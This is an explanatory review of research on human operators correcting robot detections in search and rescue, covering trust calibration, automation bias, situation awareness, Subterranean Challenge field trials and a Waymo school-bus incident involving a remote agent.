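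Letting people correct a system may even make them less sensitive to its errors. In their earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues compared participants' satisfaction and confidence before and after they learned how far off their forecasts had been. Both fell among those who had to accept the model's forecasts, but not significantly among those who could edit them, even though the edited forecasts were no better. The researchers consider this an advantage because it stops people from abandoning a good model after one bad result. Their models always forecast better than the participants did. With a poor detector, the same effect would keep a team using one it should replace, and a manufacturer could exploit this by adding an edit button that hardly changes anything.

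A search team can measure reliance in an exercise with staged casualties by comparing how often an operator accepts the robot's true reports and its false ones. Suppose one operator accepts 90% of the true reports and 80% of the false ones, while another accepts 85% and 20%. The second operator accepts fewer reports overall and might well claim to trust the robot less, but is much better at telling true reports from false ones.

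### When lower trust is closer to the truth

Whether a fall in trust is a problem depends on how much the operator trusted the system before. If a casualty detector's reports are right 80% of the time, an operator whose estimate of its accuracy falls from 95% to 82% after an hour of corrections has become better calibrated. An operator whose estimate falls from 80% to 65% will probably start rejecting reports of real casualties.

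Trust ratings, unlike estimates of accuracy, can't be checked against a real figure. One of the three statements in the face-detection studies was that the system's output was as good as a highly competent person's. A system that makes mistakes in a fifth of ordinary photographs doesn't meet that standard, so people who disagreed with the statement were right. On that item at least, the lower ratings from people who made corrections could reflect a better understanding of the system.

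Correcting also gives a lopsided picture of a detector's errors, because operators can correct only the errors they notice. In a search area with 20 casualties, for example, a detector might find 16 and raise four false alarms. The operator rejects all four false alarms and spots one of the four people the detector missed. The operator now knows of 17 casualties, 16 of which the detector found, and could reasonably conclude that it finds 94% of casualties, when it actually found 80%.

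The operator may also remember the four false alarms and think the robot's reports are less reliable than they are. The same hour of corrections could leave the operator too suspicious when the robot reports a casualty and too confident when it reports nothing. A single question about trust would average the two and hide both errors. Researchers should ask the operator separately how often the robot's reports are right and how many casualties it finds.

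Honeycutt and colleagues suggest making people aware of their own likely biases. For a search robot, the interface could show a running count, such as "48 of the last 60 reports confirmed", so that operators don't have to rely on memory. This would help with the false alarms but not with the missed casualties. The team would need results from exercises where somebody knows how many people are hidden to measure those.

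### Do the results apply to robot operators?

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people online guided a simulated robot across a grid of obstacles, debris and craters. Participants could let the robot drive itself or take over at any time, and driving into a crater ended the run. This task was closer to operating a robot than those in the experiments described above, where no participant operated one.

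In some runs, the robot's software first simulated the journey 100 times and displayed a confidence level for reaching the goal. Teams failed significantly less often with these reports, though participants also abandoned more runs. Participants' reported trust did not rise significantly with the reports, but much better driving raised it by about one standard deviation. People can therefore use a robot more appropriately without saying that they trust it more, and anyone who relied on questionnaires would have missed the benefit. However, participants in this study corrected the robot by taking over the driving and could not change what it perceived.

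Conlon and colleagues also propose measuring trust by what people do. They subtract the number of moves the participant made from the number the robot made by itself, and divide by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant makes 10, the result is 20/40, or 0.5. A value near 1 means the participant left almost every move to the robot, which is sensible only if the robot is good at the task.

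Robot operators usually have training, but it may not improve their calibration. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with West Point cadets as they identified aircraft with advice from an algorithm. The public rejected correct advice at a rate of 45.1% and the cadets at 44.4%, so a military education made no detectable difference to this error. Cadets are still students, however, and the result may not apply to an operator who has spent months with one detector. In the share-price experiment, experienced participants relied less on the algorithm than inexperienced ones, whether it was good or poor. This suggests that experience can make people more confident in themselves without making them better judges of the software.

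The experiments were also short and had low stakes. A session of the 2020 face-detection study took about 14 minutes, and leaving a box in the wrong place harmed nobody. In field trials, some operators have learned to trust a robot's autonomy with practice, which such a short session can't capture. An operator who could send medics to the wrong building has a much stronger reason to check each report. They might also be afraid to overrule the robot, because a death is harder to explain if a person rejected a correct report than if the robot never found the casualty.

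Trust may also depend on what the robot does with a correction. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader less after the leader ignored their advice. In the face-detection task, participants never saw a photograph again after correcting it. A robot operator, however, may see the robot turn away from the coat and head for a real casualty, which could well strengthen trust. But if the false label comes back a second later, the operator will feel ignored.

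The biggest difference is probably that robot operators can often decide when to correct, although some teams require them to review every report. Honeycutt and colleagues required corrections in every face-detection and text condition that included them, which they name as a limitation. If correction is optional, operators can ignore harmless errors, which should make the work less irritating and give them fewer mistakes to remember.

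Optional correction is also harder to study. An operator who already distrusts a robot will inspect its reports more closely and correct more of them, so a correlation between frequent corrections and low trust wouldn't show that correcting a robot lowers trust in it. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign operators to robots with or without editing controls, let those with the controls decide when to use them, and compare how often each group accepted true and false reports.

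## What does correcting do to situation awareness and workload?

Editing controls may also change how much of the scene an operator notices, and there are two opposite predictions about how. One is that editing keeps operators engaged. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) warn in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, that when a machine makes every decision, supervising it becomes a vigilance task, which can make people complacent and lead to mistakes. Editing at least gives operators a reason to look at the picture, because they have to decide, for example, whether a marker shows a casualty or a coat.

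The second prediction is that editing keeps the operator's attention on the boxes already drawn and leaves less time for everything else. The same review notes that the more manual work people have to do, the fewer vehicles they can usually supervise. Suppose a robot sends a report every 30 seconds, and the operator spends ten seconds correcting each one and sees nothing else while doing so. If the robot drives past an unmarked person who stays in view for four seconds, there is a 20% chance the operator will be busy correcting for all four. If each correction takes only three seconds, the operator will always have at least one second to see the person.

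Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on *target cueing*, in which a display points people towards something it has marked. Participants could follow or ignore the cues, but not edit them.

### What people miss beside a marked target

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them from the US military, look for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls around them. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a frame when the target came into view.

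Two of every 20 trials also contained a nuclear device, which the display never marked. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, and the researchers made it stand out from the terrain more than the other targets.

The arrows greatly reduced the time participants needed to find mines, without a significant change in accuracy. But they made participants more likely to miss the nuclear device, which was the most important target. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and 53% when it was near a marked tank.

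The researchers call this cognitive tunnelling, and others call it attentional narrowing. A simple model of search helps to explain it. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the average time to find a target among *n* similar objects as

search time = *a* + *nT*/2

where *T* is the time needed to inspect and dismiss one object, and *a* covers confirming the target and responding. On average, people find the target after inspecting half the objects. With a perfect cue, they inspect only one, and the time falls to *a* + *T*. In a room with 48 objects, the cue saves them from looking at about 23 others, which is why it is so fast. But if one of those 23 is something important that nobody has marked, they have lost the chance to come across it.

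This effect is probably smaller in a rescue than in the 1998 experiment. Each trial ended once the participant reported one object. If the arrow led participants straight to the tank, they might have reported it before looking at the device, which was up to 15 degrees away. A rescue operator keeps searching after the first find and may notice the second object later. The comparison also used tanks in one case and soldiers in the other, so the arrow may not account for the whole difference.

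The narrowing was weaker when people had reason to doubt the cues. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) tested 16 military personnel with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. Participants were again worse at detecting unmarked, unexpected targets when a marked one appeared with them, but they found more of these unexpected targets when the cues were only partly reliable.

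This gives some support to the first prediction. Regularly correcting errors reminds the operator that the display can be wrong, and may lead them to look around more. But each correction also makes the map more accurate. After an hour of deleting markers on coats, the remaining markers may all be correct, and the operator may be more inclined to assume that the unmarked aisles are empty.

### Following a mark that is wrong

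*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without adequately checking the information behind it. In the market, an operator shows automation bias by accepting the coat as a casualty because the robot has labelled it as one. If the operator overlooks the person under the tarpaulin because a marker has drawn their attention elsewhere, that is attentional narrowing.

Warden and colleagues measured automation bias in 56 students, who wore augmented-reality headsets and searched a room for one of 48 objects made of toy bricks. Before each search, they had five seconds to study a picture of the target. They searched either unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its location, or an icon that kept its picture in view. For half the students, the cue indicated a similar but wrong object in 17% of trials. The researchers had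 told these students that the cues might be unreliable.

Without a cue, students were right 65% of the time. With the arrow, they were right 89% of the time when it was correct and 13% when it was wrong. The pattern was almost the same with the map. With the icon, they were right 80% of the time when it was correct and 43% when it was wrong, though the article also gives 57% for the second figure.

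The icon probably did less harm than the arrow because students had to compare its picture with the objects in the room. The arrow took them straight to one object, which they had to check against their memory of the picture. This supports showing a robot's operator the raw image beside each label, but the checking took time, and students were slower with the icon than with no cue.

Rejecting a wrong arrow was also slow, taking students 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for accepting the wrong object. When the arrow was wrong, the true target was not in the room, so a careful student might have searched everywhere before deciding it was missing. The target's absence also makes the 13% hard to compare with the 65% for unaided searches. The 13% is fairly imprecise too, because each student saw only two wrong arrows.

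Even so, a compelling cue can be worth having if it is right often enough. If the arrow is right 83% of the time, overall accuracy is

0.83 × 89% + 0.17 × 13% ≈ 76%

which is better than the 65% without it. At these rates, the arrow would stop helping if it were right less than about 68% of the time. People would probably follow it less readily by then, so the real limit may be lower. But many casualty detectors fall well below this level of reliability, and an arrow pointing to each of their reports could easily do more harm than good.

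The way a display presents a mark also affects how readily people follow it. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. According to Warden and colleagues' summary, soldiers did better with the helmet display when the cue was correct, but it caused more trouble when the cue pointed to a non-target. People may likewise follow a robot's reports more readily when they appear as boxes over the live video than when they appear in a list.

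An edit control could reduce automation bias if it makes the operator inspect each marker before accepting it. It does not reduce attentional narrowing and could worsen it, because the operator spends longer looking at places the robot has already marked. An experiment that counts only the false markers people delete would therefore measure the benefit of editing but not this possible harm.

### What questions about the screen can measure

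In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested whether a more informative display improves awareness. They questioned 45 students as the students watched a simulated ground robot travel with an infantry squad. The study compared three displays, which corresponded to the levels of the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. The first showed the current state of the robot's battery, communications and other resources. The second added zones where the terrain or enemy fire could harm the robot, or where conditions would help it. The third added predictions and marked which information was uncertain.

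Each display had 15 students, and the questions included which resources were in good condition and which had last declined. These are the main results:

| Measure | Current state | With zones | With zones, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on four questions | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Trust before the task | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
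| Workload, out of 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

A combined test of the four questions showed a significant difference between displays, but none of the follow-up comparisons were significant. Trust rose only in the group that saw the zones without the predictions. The overall difference in how trust changed was barely significant, and again none of the follow-up comparisons were. Scores on a second questionnaire, about trust in the robot, also rose only in that group, but the difference was far from significant. Workload didn't differ significantly.

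These null results don't establish that the displays were equally good. With 15 people per group, a simple comparison has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The true difference would need to exceed one standard deviation for that chance to reach 80%. Boyce and colleagues say the experiment is best treated as a pilot.

The second and third groups scored 85.9% and 86.7% on the question about which resources were in good condition. Given the spread of their scores, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about nine percentage points either way. This null result therefore doesn't rule out a difference of five points, which could matter to a search team.

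The choice of questions also limits what the answers can show. The researchers left three questions out of the comparison of all the displays because they concerned hazard zones, which the first display didn't show. When asked which hazard the robot had last passed through, the group with that display scored 37% and the other two groups about 80%, but this gap doesn't mean that the first group was paying less attention.

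Repetition may also have helped people. Each question came up 18 times, so participants could learn what to watch for, whereas a real operator does not know in advance which details will matter.

Students who were shown more information did not necessarily use more of it. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display had been useful, 11 of the 15 students in the second group named the zones. In the third group, only three named the zones, while 12 named the basic status icons. The third group may have relied on the simplest information because the display showed too much.

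Questions about the robot's markers would be especially misleading in a test of editing, because an operator who has just corrected a marker will probably remember where it is, even if they noticed little elsewhere. Researchers should also ask about things the robot left unmarked, such as whether anyone was lying in the last aisle.

### Less effort with the robot's detections on screen

Displaying detections can reduce workload, at least when the scene is hard to see. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 people assisted a simulated automated shuttle at a junction where the traffic signal had failed. They watched the oncoming traffic, chose a gap and pressed a button to let the shuttle turn left. In half the conditions, the display drew 3D boxes around the relevant road users. In half the conditions, fog cut visibility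 to 25 metres.

The boxes raised participants' ratings of their own awareness, lowered their mental workload and reduced collisions, mainly in fog. With the boxes on, people performed about as well in fog as in clear weather. But they took longer to decide than they did without the boxes, possibly because they checked the traffic more carefully or because the boxes gave them more to process.

The study also compared the driver's view, a view from above and behind the vehicle, and a view from directly overhead. The choice of view had no significant overall effect on awareness or workload, though its effect on awareness depended on the fog and the boxes. Marking the road users helped more than changing the view for this task.

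The awareness scores need some care because the questionnaire combines awareness with something close to workload. It calculates

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

If the boxes lower a participant's rating of demand by three points, the awareness score rises by three even if the participant understands the junction no better. The drop in collisions is stronger evidence that people perceived more. But the researchers did not vary the accuracy of the boxes, so the study can't show how people would have coped if the boxes had marked a car that wasn't there or missed a cyclist.

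In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested a more general kind of information in a mock disaster area. A robot drove along a planned route, and the operator could take over to explore. Throughout the five-minute mission, the operator also had to compare pairs of 3D shapes, to simulate other duties. In one of two runs, the screen showed scores from 0 to 1 for radiation, laser noise and signs of human activity. The software inferred human activity from personal belongings.

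With the scores on screen, the 14 people in the analysis reported significantly lower workload and more trust in their own awareness, and they switched to manual driving sooner when the situation changed. They did not find significantly more victims or do significantly better at comparing shapes, so the reported drop in workload did not clearly free them to do more. The study did not question them about the scene, so their greater trust in their awareness does not show that they were more aware.

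The improvements are provisional for other reasons too. Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, and even the workload result would narrowly miss the stricter threshold usually applied to that many tests. A sound alerted people when a score rose, which alone could explain why they switched faster. The runs with and without the scores also used different arena layouts, which may have contributed to the improvements.

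A display can also show people what has changed since an earlier visit. Ruan and colleagues describe a system that compares a robot's current lidar readings with a baseline and displays the differences, which helps people keep track of a cluttered scene. Christopher Reardon and colleagues use an augmented reality headset to overlay the changes a robot has found on the wearer's surroundings. The person then has to judge whether a change matters. A moved crate may be harmless or blocking the only way out. Judging a change is different from correcting the robot's record of it. Highlighting changes could also draw attention away from a casualty who was there all along.

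### Separating editing from looking

Whether editing a robot's detections improves situation awareness or adds to workload remains an open question, because none of these experiments compared people who could edit the detections with people who saw the same detections but could not edit them. The face-detection studies by Honeycutt and colleagues did assign some people to correct boxes and others only to judge them, but they measured trust and perceived accuracy. Feiler's participants rated perception modification as less demanding than direct control, but that compares editing with driving the robot.

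Yeh and Wickens's experiment comes closest to testing active involvement. Half the participants steered through the terrain, while the other half watched a route that one of the active participants had taken. Steering had no direct effect on trust in the display. But each half had only eight people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and steering changes what a person sees next without changing any of the marks.

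Researchers could adapt this pairing to study correction. One person would correct a robot's detections while a second watched a recording of the same screen, including every correction. A third would watch the uncorrected detections. All three would report casualties, including some the robot had missed, and do the same second task, which would measure their spare capacity.

Comparing the first two people would isolate the effect of editing, because both see the same corrected picture. If editors noticed more of the unmarked casualties than their partners did, editing would seem to keep people engaged. If they noticed fewer, correcting boxes would be taking attention from the rest of the scene. Comparing the second and third people would show how much a corrected picture helps someone who did no editing, such as a medic reading the map after the operator has corrected it.

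## Do teams perform better when the operator can step in?

A search team cares about awareness and workload mainly because they affect how many casualties it finds. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Team CSIRO Data61 tried to measure this effect with real robots by comparing missions in which an operator could direct them with missions in which the operator could not intervene. The team found more objects when the operator could step in, but most of the gain came from getting robots past an obstruction. Correcting the robots' reports probably added little.

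### Twelve missions, with and without control

The study covers 16 missions, but the comparison uses only 12. The other four were hour-long runs in caves in Queensland, which the researchers analysed afterwards. The operators drove the robots by remote control for less than nine minutes in total. The team scored 16 of 44 objects, of which robots on the ground found 14 and the operators identified two by inspecting the map. This suggested that the robots might manage alone, so the researchers designed a controlled test.

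The trials took place over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane, on three courses with rocks, ramps, stairs and dark passages. Each course held 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets, backpacks and a mannequin representing a survivor. Missions lasted 30 minutes, and most used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot. A report scored a point if it gave the right class of object and a position within five metres of the true one.

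Two operators, who had each completed about 100 missions before, ran every course twice. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could drive a robot, set waypoints or tell the robots which areas to explore first. In the second, the operator sent the robots to a common starting point and then had to leave them alone. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed every robot.

The second arrangement was almost fully autonomous, but the detectors raised so many false alarms that the operator still had to review the detections and submit the right ones. The operator could not correct a wrong label or position, even if the image made the error obvious.

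| Missions | Course | Objects found with the operator in control | Objects found by robots left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | | 90 | 79 |

(The researchers give the second total as 81, which apparently includes two objects that the operator submitted after time ran out in mission 8.)

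Seven of the 11 extra objects come from missions 5 and 6, where an added obstacle had left only a narrow gap into part of the course. With the operator in control, the robots got through and carried on. Without the operator, one robot squeezed through, but its software gave it no further task there. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough. Excluding these two missions, the totals are 76 out of 80 with the operator and 72 out of 80 without.

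Teams did better when the operator could step in for three of the six pairs, and the other three were tied. If stepping in made no difference, all three untied pairs would still come out in the operator's favour one time in eight by chance. Six pairs and two operators are too few to settle the question, though the gain on the blocked course is large and has an obvious cause.

The teams with an operator in control mapped about 17,700 square metres in total, 11% more than the robots alone, and their robots travelled 14% further. But in the five other pairs, both teams ended with roughly equal coverage, so the blocked course probably accounts for most of the difference in coverage too.

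The safety results show almost nothing about whether operator control helps, because there were only five safety events. Two happened with the operator in control, when one robot fell into a ditch and an observer stopped another on a steep ramp. Three happened without the operator in control, when one robot caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled at temporary fencing. The researchers describe this as a 34% reduction per hour of robot time, but two and three is the most even split possible for five events.

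### Directing robots delays the checking

Operators in control got their first detection 38 seconds sooner on average, but they were slower to deal with what the robots sent them:

| Average time | Operator in control | Robots left alone |
|---|---|---|
| From the robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

An operator who is guiding a robot through a gap can't also review images of backpacks. One operator said that using the joystick made it impossible to do anything else. Both operators rated the missions they controlled as significantly more demanding, although they drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. The robots spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy, a mode in which the operator marks an area or a path as a priority and the robots bid for the resulting tasks.

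Some of the difference in speed may come from the order of the missions. The missions where the robots worked alone always came second, on the same course with the objects in the same places, so the operator had already seen most of the objects. The team also had not aimed for fast submission.

Even so, delays of this size can matter. In the final of the Subterranean Challenge, Team CSIRO Data61 tied for the top score but came second on a tiebreak based on the time of the last detection. In mission 8, a robot detected a rope 31 seconds before the end, but the operator reviewed the detection too late for it to score. A casualty with severe bleeding might not survive a much longer delay.

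### Checking, correcting and directing

An operator can contribute by checking reports, correcting them and directing movement. The experiment removed correcting and directing together, so the 11 extra objects are the combined result of both. It never removed checking, so it can't show how the robots would have done if nobody had checked their reports.

The interviews suggest that corrections were worth perhaps a point in some missions. In mission 1, the operator had to fix the positions of two objects by clicking around them on the map, and thought one point would have been impossible without this. After mission 4, an operator said that an object the detector had missed was visible in another frame, so a person might have spotted it. By comparison, getting the robots past the narrow gap was worth up to seven points.

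Team MARBLE, which came third in the final, gained much more from corrections, which accounted for seven of its 18 points. The operator also drove one robot through fog, which led to six points, and another down a narrow cave corridor, which led to two, according to the text of Biggie and colleagues' article, though a table in the same article swaps the two figures. These eight points can't simply be added to the seven from corrections, because the detector may have missed an object in the foggy tunnel, and that point would be counted twice.

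The two teams' detectors probably explain part of the difference. MARBLE's detector failed to report five of the 11 visible objects that the team eventually scored, so the operator had a lot to add. CSIRO Data61 used a low detection threshold, so its operators mostly removed false alarms. A team that tunes its detector to miss very little should gain more from letting operators reject detections than from letting them add objects.

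MARBLE's additions also required few extra resources. The team began sending live video from its Spot robots only during the final event, when it noticed spare capacity on its radio network. The robots sent one compressed image a second. The operator found four of the five added objects in this live video and the fifth, a helmet, while looking through stored images near the end.

### The robots that rolled over

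Stepping in can also do damage. In a cave run outside the 12 controlled missions, CSIRO Data61's operators lost confidence in the robots' autonomy and took over. One operator said this caused robots to roll over and damaged hardware, and concluded that the autonomy had improved enough for operators to trust it.

Watching the robots work alone strengthened that view. One operator said afterwards that the robots were more capable than he had thought, though less efficient than when he could step in, and that he might rely on the autonomy a bit more. Another remark after the last mission was that the robots seemed to have covered the course faster than the operator had, and they did find all 16 objects there about four minutes sooner on their own.

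The operators did not draw this lesson from every mission. After the robots missed part of a course in mission 10, one said he would definitely have sent a robot there. He also thought he might have prevented the fall in mission 2 by steering the robot away from some grass. One operator said a bad mood after technical trouble had made him want to step in more often.

Both operators also belonged to the team that had developed the system, so they had reason to be pleased when it worked. Their experience also matters, because the novices in Jiang and colleagues' simulated tunnels stepped in sooner and helped less. The CSIRO Data61 operators suggested that newcomers start by watching the robots complete a course without help, which might teach them to wait before stepping in.

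*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes the team's earlier move in the same direction. Early field trials led the team to prioritize autonomy over better communications and over relying on one operator for all higher-level guidance. The operator's job was reduced to helping stuck robots and setting priorities.

The rollovers are a good argument against taking the controls too readily. They have little bearing on whether an operator should relabel a coat, because changing a label doesn't steer a robot on a slope.

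### How teams reported objects to the judges

The rules of the Subterranean Challenge made checking reports valuable, because a wrong report scored nothing and used up one of a team's limited attempts. In the earlier rounds, each course had 20 hidden objects and a team could submit 40 reports. The final had 40 objects and a limit of 45 reports, according to the CSIRO Data61 researchers, or 40 reports, according to Biggie and colleagues.

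Suppose a team's robots produce 100 reports, of which 20 are new and correct. If the software submitted them in the order they arrived, it would score about eight points before reaching a limit of 40 submissions. An operator who recognised the false and repeated ones could submit all 20 good reports and score 20 points. A real rescue has no such limit, but medics can visit only so many places in an hour, so the operator's check helps in much the same way.

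CSIRO Data61, MARBLE, CERBERUS and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB each had its single operator decide what to send. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's interface. The operator stepped through the detections with their images, confirmed or rejected each one, and could change any of its properties. The operator could also drag a marker to a better position when a robot's estimate of its own location had drifted. Rejected detections stayed on the map as small grey cubes.

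*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* describes how the winning team's operator reviewed detections in two steps. A sound announced each new detection, and accepting it placed a marker on the shared map. The operator then decided whether to send the marker to the judges or delete it. The second step gave the operator another chance to catch a mistake and gave the mapping software time to improve the marker's position before it was sent.

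At MARBLE's first event, its operator noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location, and the team's editing controls addressed this problem, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). By the final, the base station software also merged reports of the same type of object within three metres of one another, greyed out repeats and made new reports flash.

One feature of the contest made correcting positions much easier than it would be in a disaster. The scoring server told the operator at once whether a report had earned a point, so the operator could move a marker and try again. MARBLE submitted 34 reports:

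| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Scored a point | 18 |
| Right kind of object, but more than five metres out | 11 |
| No such object nearby | 5 |

Fifteen of these reports were for phones and small cubes that gave off a radio signal, and they earned five points. The robots could detect the signals but not locate their source, so the software reported the robot's own position and the operator had to work out a better one. As *CERBERUS* describes, the team also resubmitted rejected reports once its map had improved. In a collapsed building, an operator would not find out that a marker was seven metres off until a rescuer had gone to look.

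CERBERUS left the decision to one operator, whose errors were a significant share of the mistakes in the team's first two rounds. The team blamed the pressure of the contest, the use of several computers to control the robots, and too little practice in unknown environments. For the final, it put everything on one computer and let only the selected robot stream images, so that the operator could concentrate on one robot at a time. The team won, but it had also improved its robots, so the victory doesn't show how much the new interface helped.

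### Virtual models in the Robotics Challenge

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, humanoid robots had to do jobs such as opening a door or turning a valve. A robot that misjudged a valve's position by a few centimetres could not grip it. Operators helped by placing a virtual model of the object over the robot's sensor data. For example, Johnson and colleagues built a virtual hose for the contest's simulated stage.

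The contest results can't show how many points were due to the models, because the teams had different robots, software and operators. Operators could also do harm in the contest. The CERBERUS team compares its operator errors with similar findings from several teams in the Robotics Challenge.

### Stacking cups with an unreliable robot

A 2020 laboratory study, *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface* by White, Bisland and colleagues, tested more directly what happens when a robot becomes less reliable and a person can deal with its most common mistake. In the study, 25 people, nearly all with a technical background, used a two-armed robot to stack three cups into a pyramid. They chose a cup and a destination on the camera image, and the robot did the rest.

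The software watched a marker on each cup. If the cup's height did not change while the robot was supposed to be lifting it, the software assumed that the grasp had failed and offered three buttons:

- "Try again" had the robot repeat the grasp.
- "Cancel" stopped the action.
- "Continue" told the robot to carry on because the grasp had worked after all.

The last button corrects the robot's perception. In a pilot study, the check for failed grasps caught more than 95% of them, but up to 30% of its warnings were false, usually because something hid the marker from the camera. A participant who could see the cup in the gripper overruled the warning.

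White and colleagues first compared this interface with a gamepad that controlled the robot's movements directly. With no errors added, participants worked faster with the interface and rated it less demanding on every scale. The researchers then made the robot misplace its hand in 15%, 30% or 45% of grasps, in random order. The task took longer as errors increased, but the workload ratings did not change significantly, except that participants were more frustrated at 45% than at 15%. Only one person switched to preferring the gamepad at the highest error rate.

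A simple calculation suggests why. If each attempt fails independently, grasping three cups takes about 3.5 attempts on average at a 15% error rate and 5.5 at a 45% rate. The two extra attempts take time, but each requires only one more click from the participant.

The study doesn't prove that the buttons kept the workload steady, because nobody used the unreliable robot without them. With 25 people, it could also have missed a modest rise in workload. Mistakes were easy to recover from in this task, because the software detected nearly every failure and a failed grasp could be repeated. A search robot that reports a coat as a casualty gives no such warning, and one that has driven past a person may not go back.

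### What newer studies change

These field results come from robots built around 2021. One CSIRO Data61 operator said the autonomy had advanced significantly in the previous six to 12 months. Better software for getting through narrow gaps could remove most of the operators' advantage in the 12 missions, and better detectors would leave less for MARBLE's operator to add. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much an operator would add today, but they do show where to look for an operator's contribution.

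Two more recent projects used simulators, so their results can't replace these figures. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), Dallas, Qiang and colleagues had 66 people supervise two ground vehicles searching for yellow cars. The vehicles sometimes flagged a red or blue car by mistake, and participants had to remove the flag. Participants also took over the driving when a vehicle requested help, and counted objects in photographs as a second task.

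Between two missions, an experimenter reviewed four moments from the first with each participant. One group saw a replay that highlighted hazards, flagged objects and the vehicles' level of autonomy, another saw a plain screen recording, and the third heard only a spoken account. All three groups did better in the second mission, and the type of review made no significant difference to performance. However, the highlighted replay improved situation awareness most among people who had started with little of it.

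Since every group had some kind of review, part of the improvement may just be practice. Each mission included only four flagging decisions, so the study provides little evidence about how well people correct detections. But it somewhat supports the CSIRO Data61 operators' idea that newcomers can learn from watching robots, at least if the replay shows what the robots detected.

In *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which an operator searches with a drone and a ground robot. It records what the operator looks at, decides and does, along with the state of both robots. In their example mission, the operator spots a survivor in the ground robot's raw video and marks the position on the map, much as MARBLE's operator did underground. The researchers have not yet reported whether this helps a team find more people. But with these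 logs, they could count points from corrections separately from points from steering, which was not possible for the 12 missions in Brisbane.

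## What happens when the operator's correction is wrong?

In the Subterranean Challenge, a wrong edit usually wasted one of a team's submissions. On a public road, a wrong correction can put people in danger. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote agent gave a wrong answer to the car's query.

### The school bus in Austin

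The official account so far is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB describes this information as preliminary.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road has no central divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

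A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus presumably had human drivers, so the incident doesn't show that remote agents make this mistake more often than people at the wheel do.

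The NTSB has not determined why the agent said "No" or why the car acted on the answer, and its report doesn't describe what the agent could see. The agent may have misread a clear picture, or another vehicle may have hidden the stop arms. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies' remote operators, raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. This seems unlikely if the connection was working normally, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres.

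Some news reports made claims that the evidence doesn't support. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB reports only the order of events. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) mistakenly places the car behind the bus.

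Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo explains that cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

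Waymo vehicles kept passing school buses illegally, and the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

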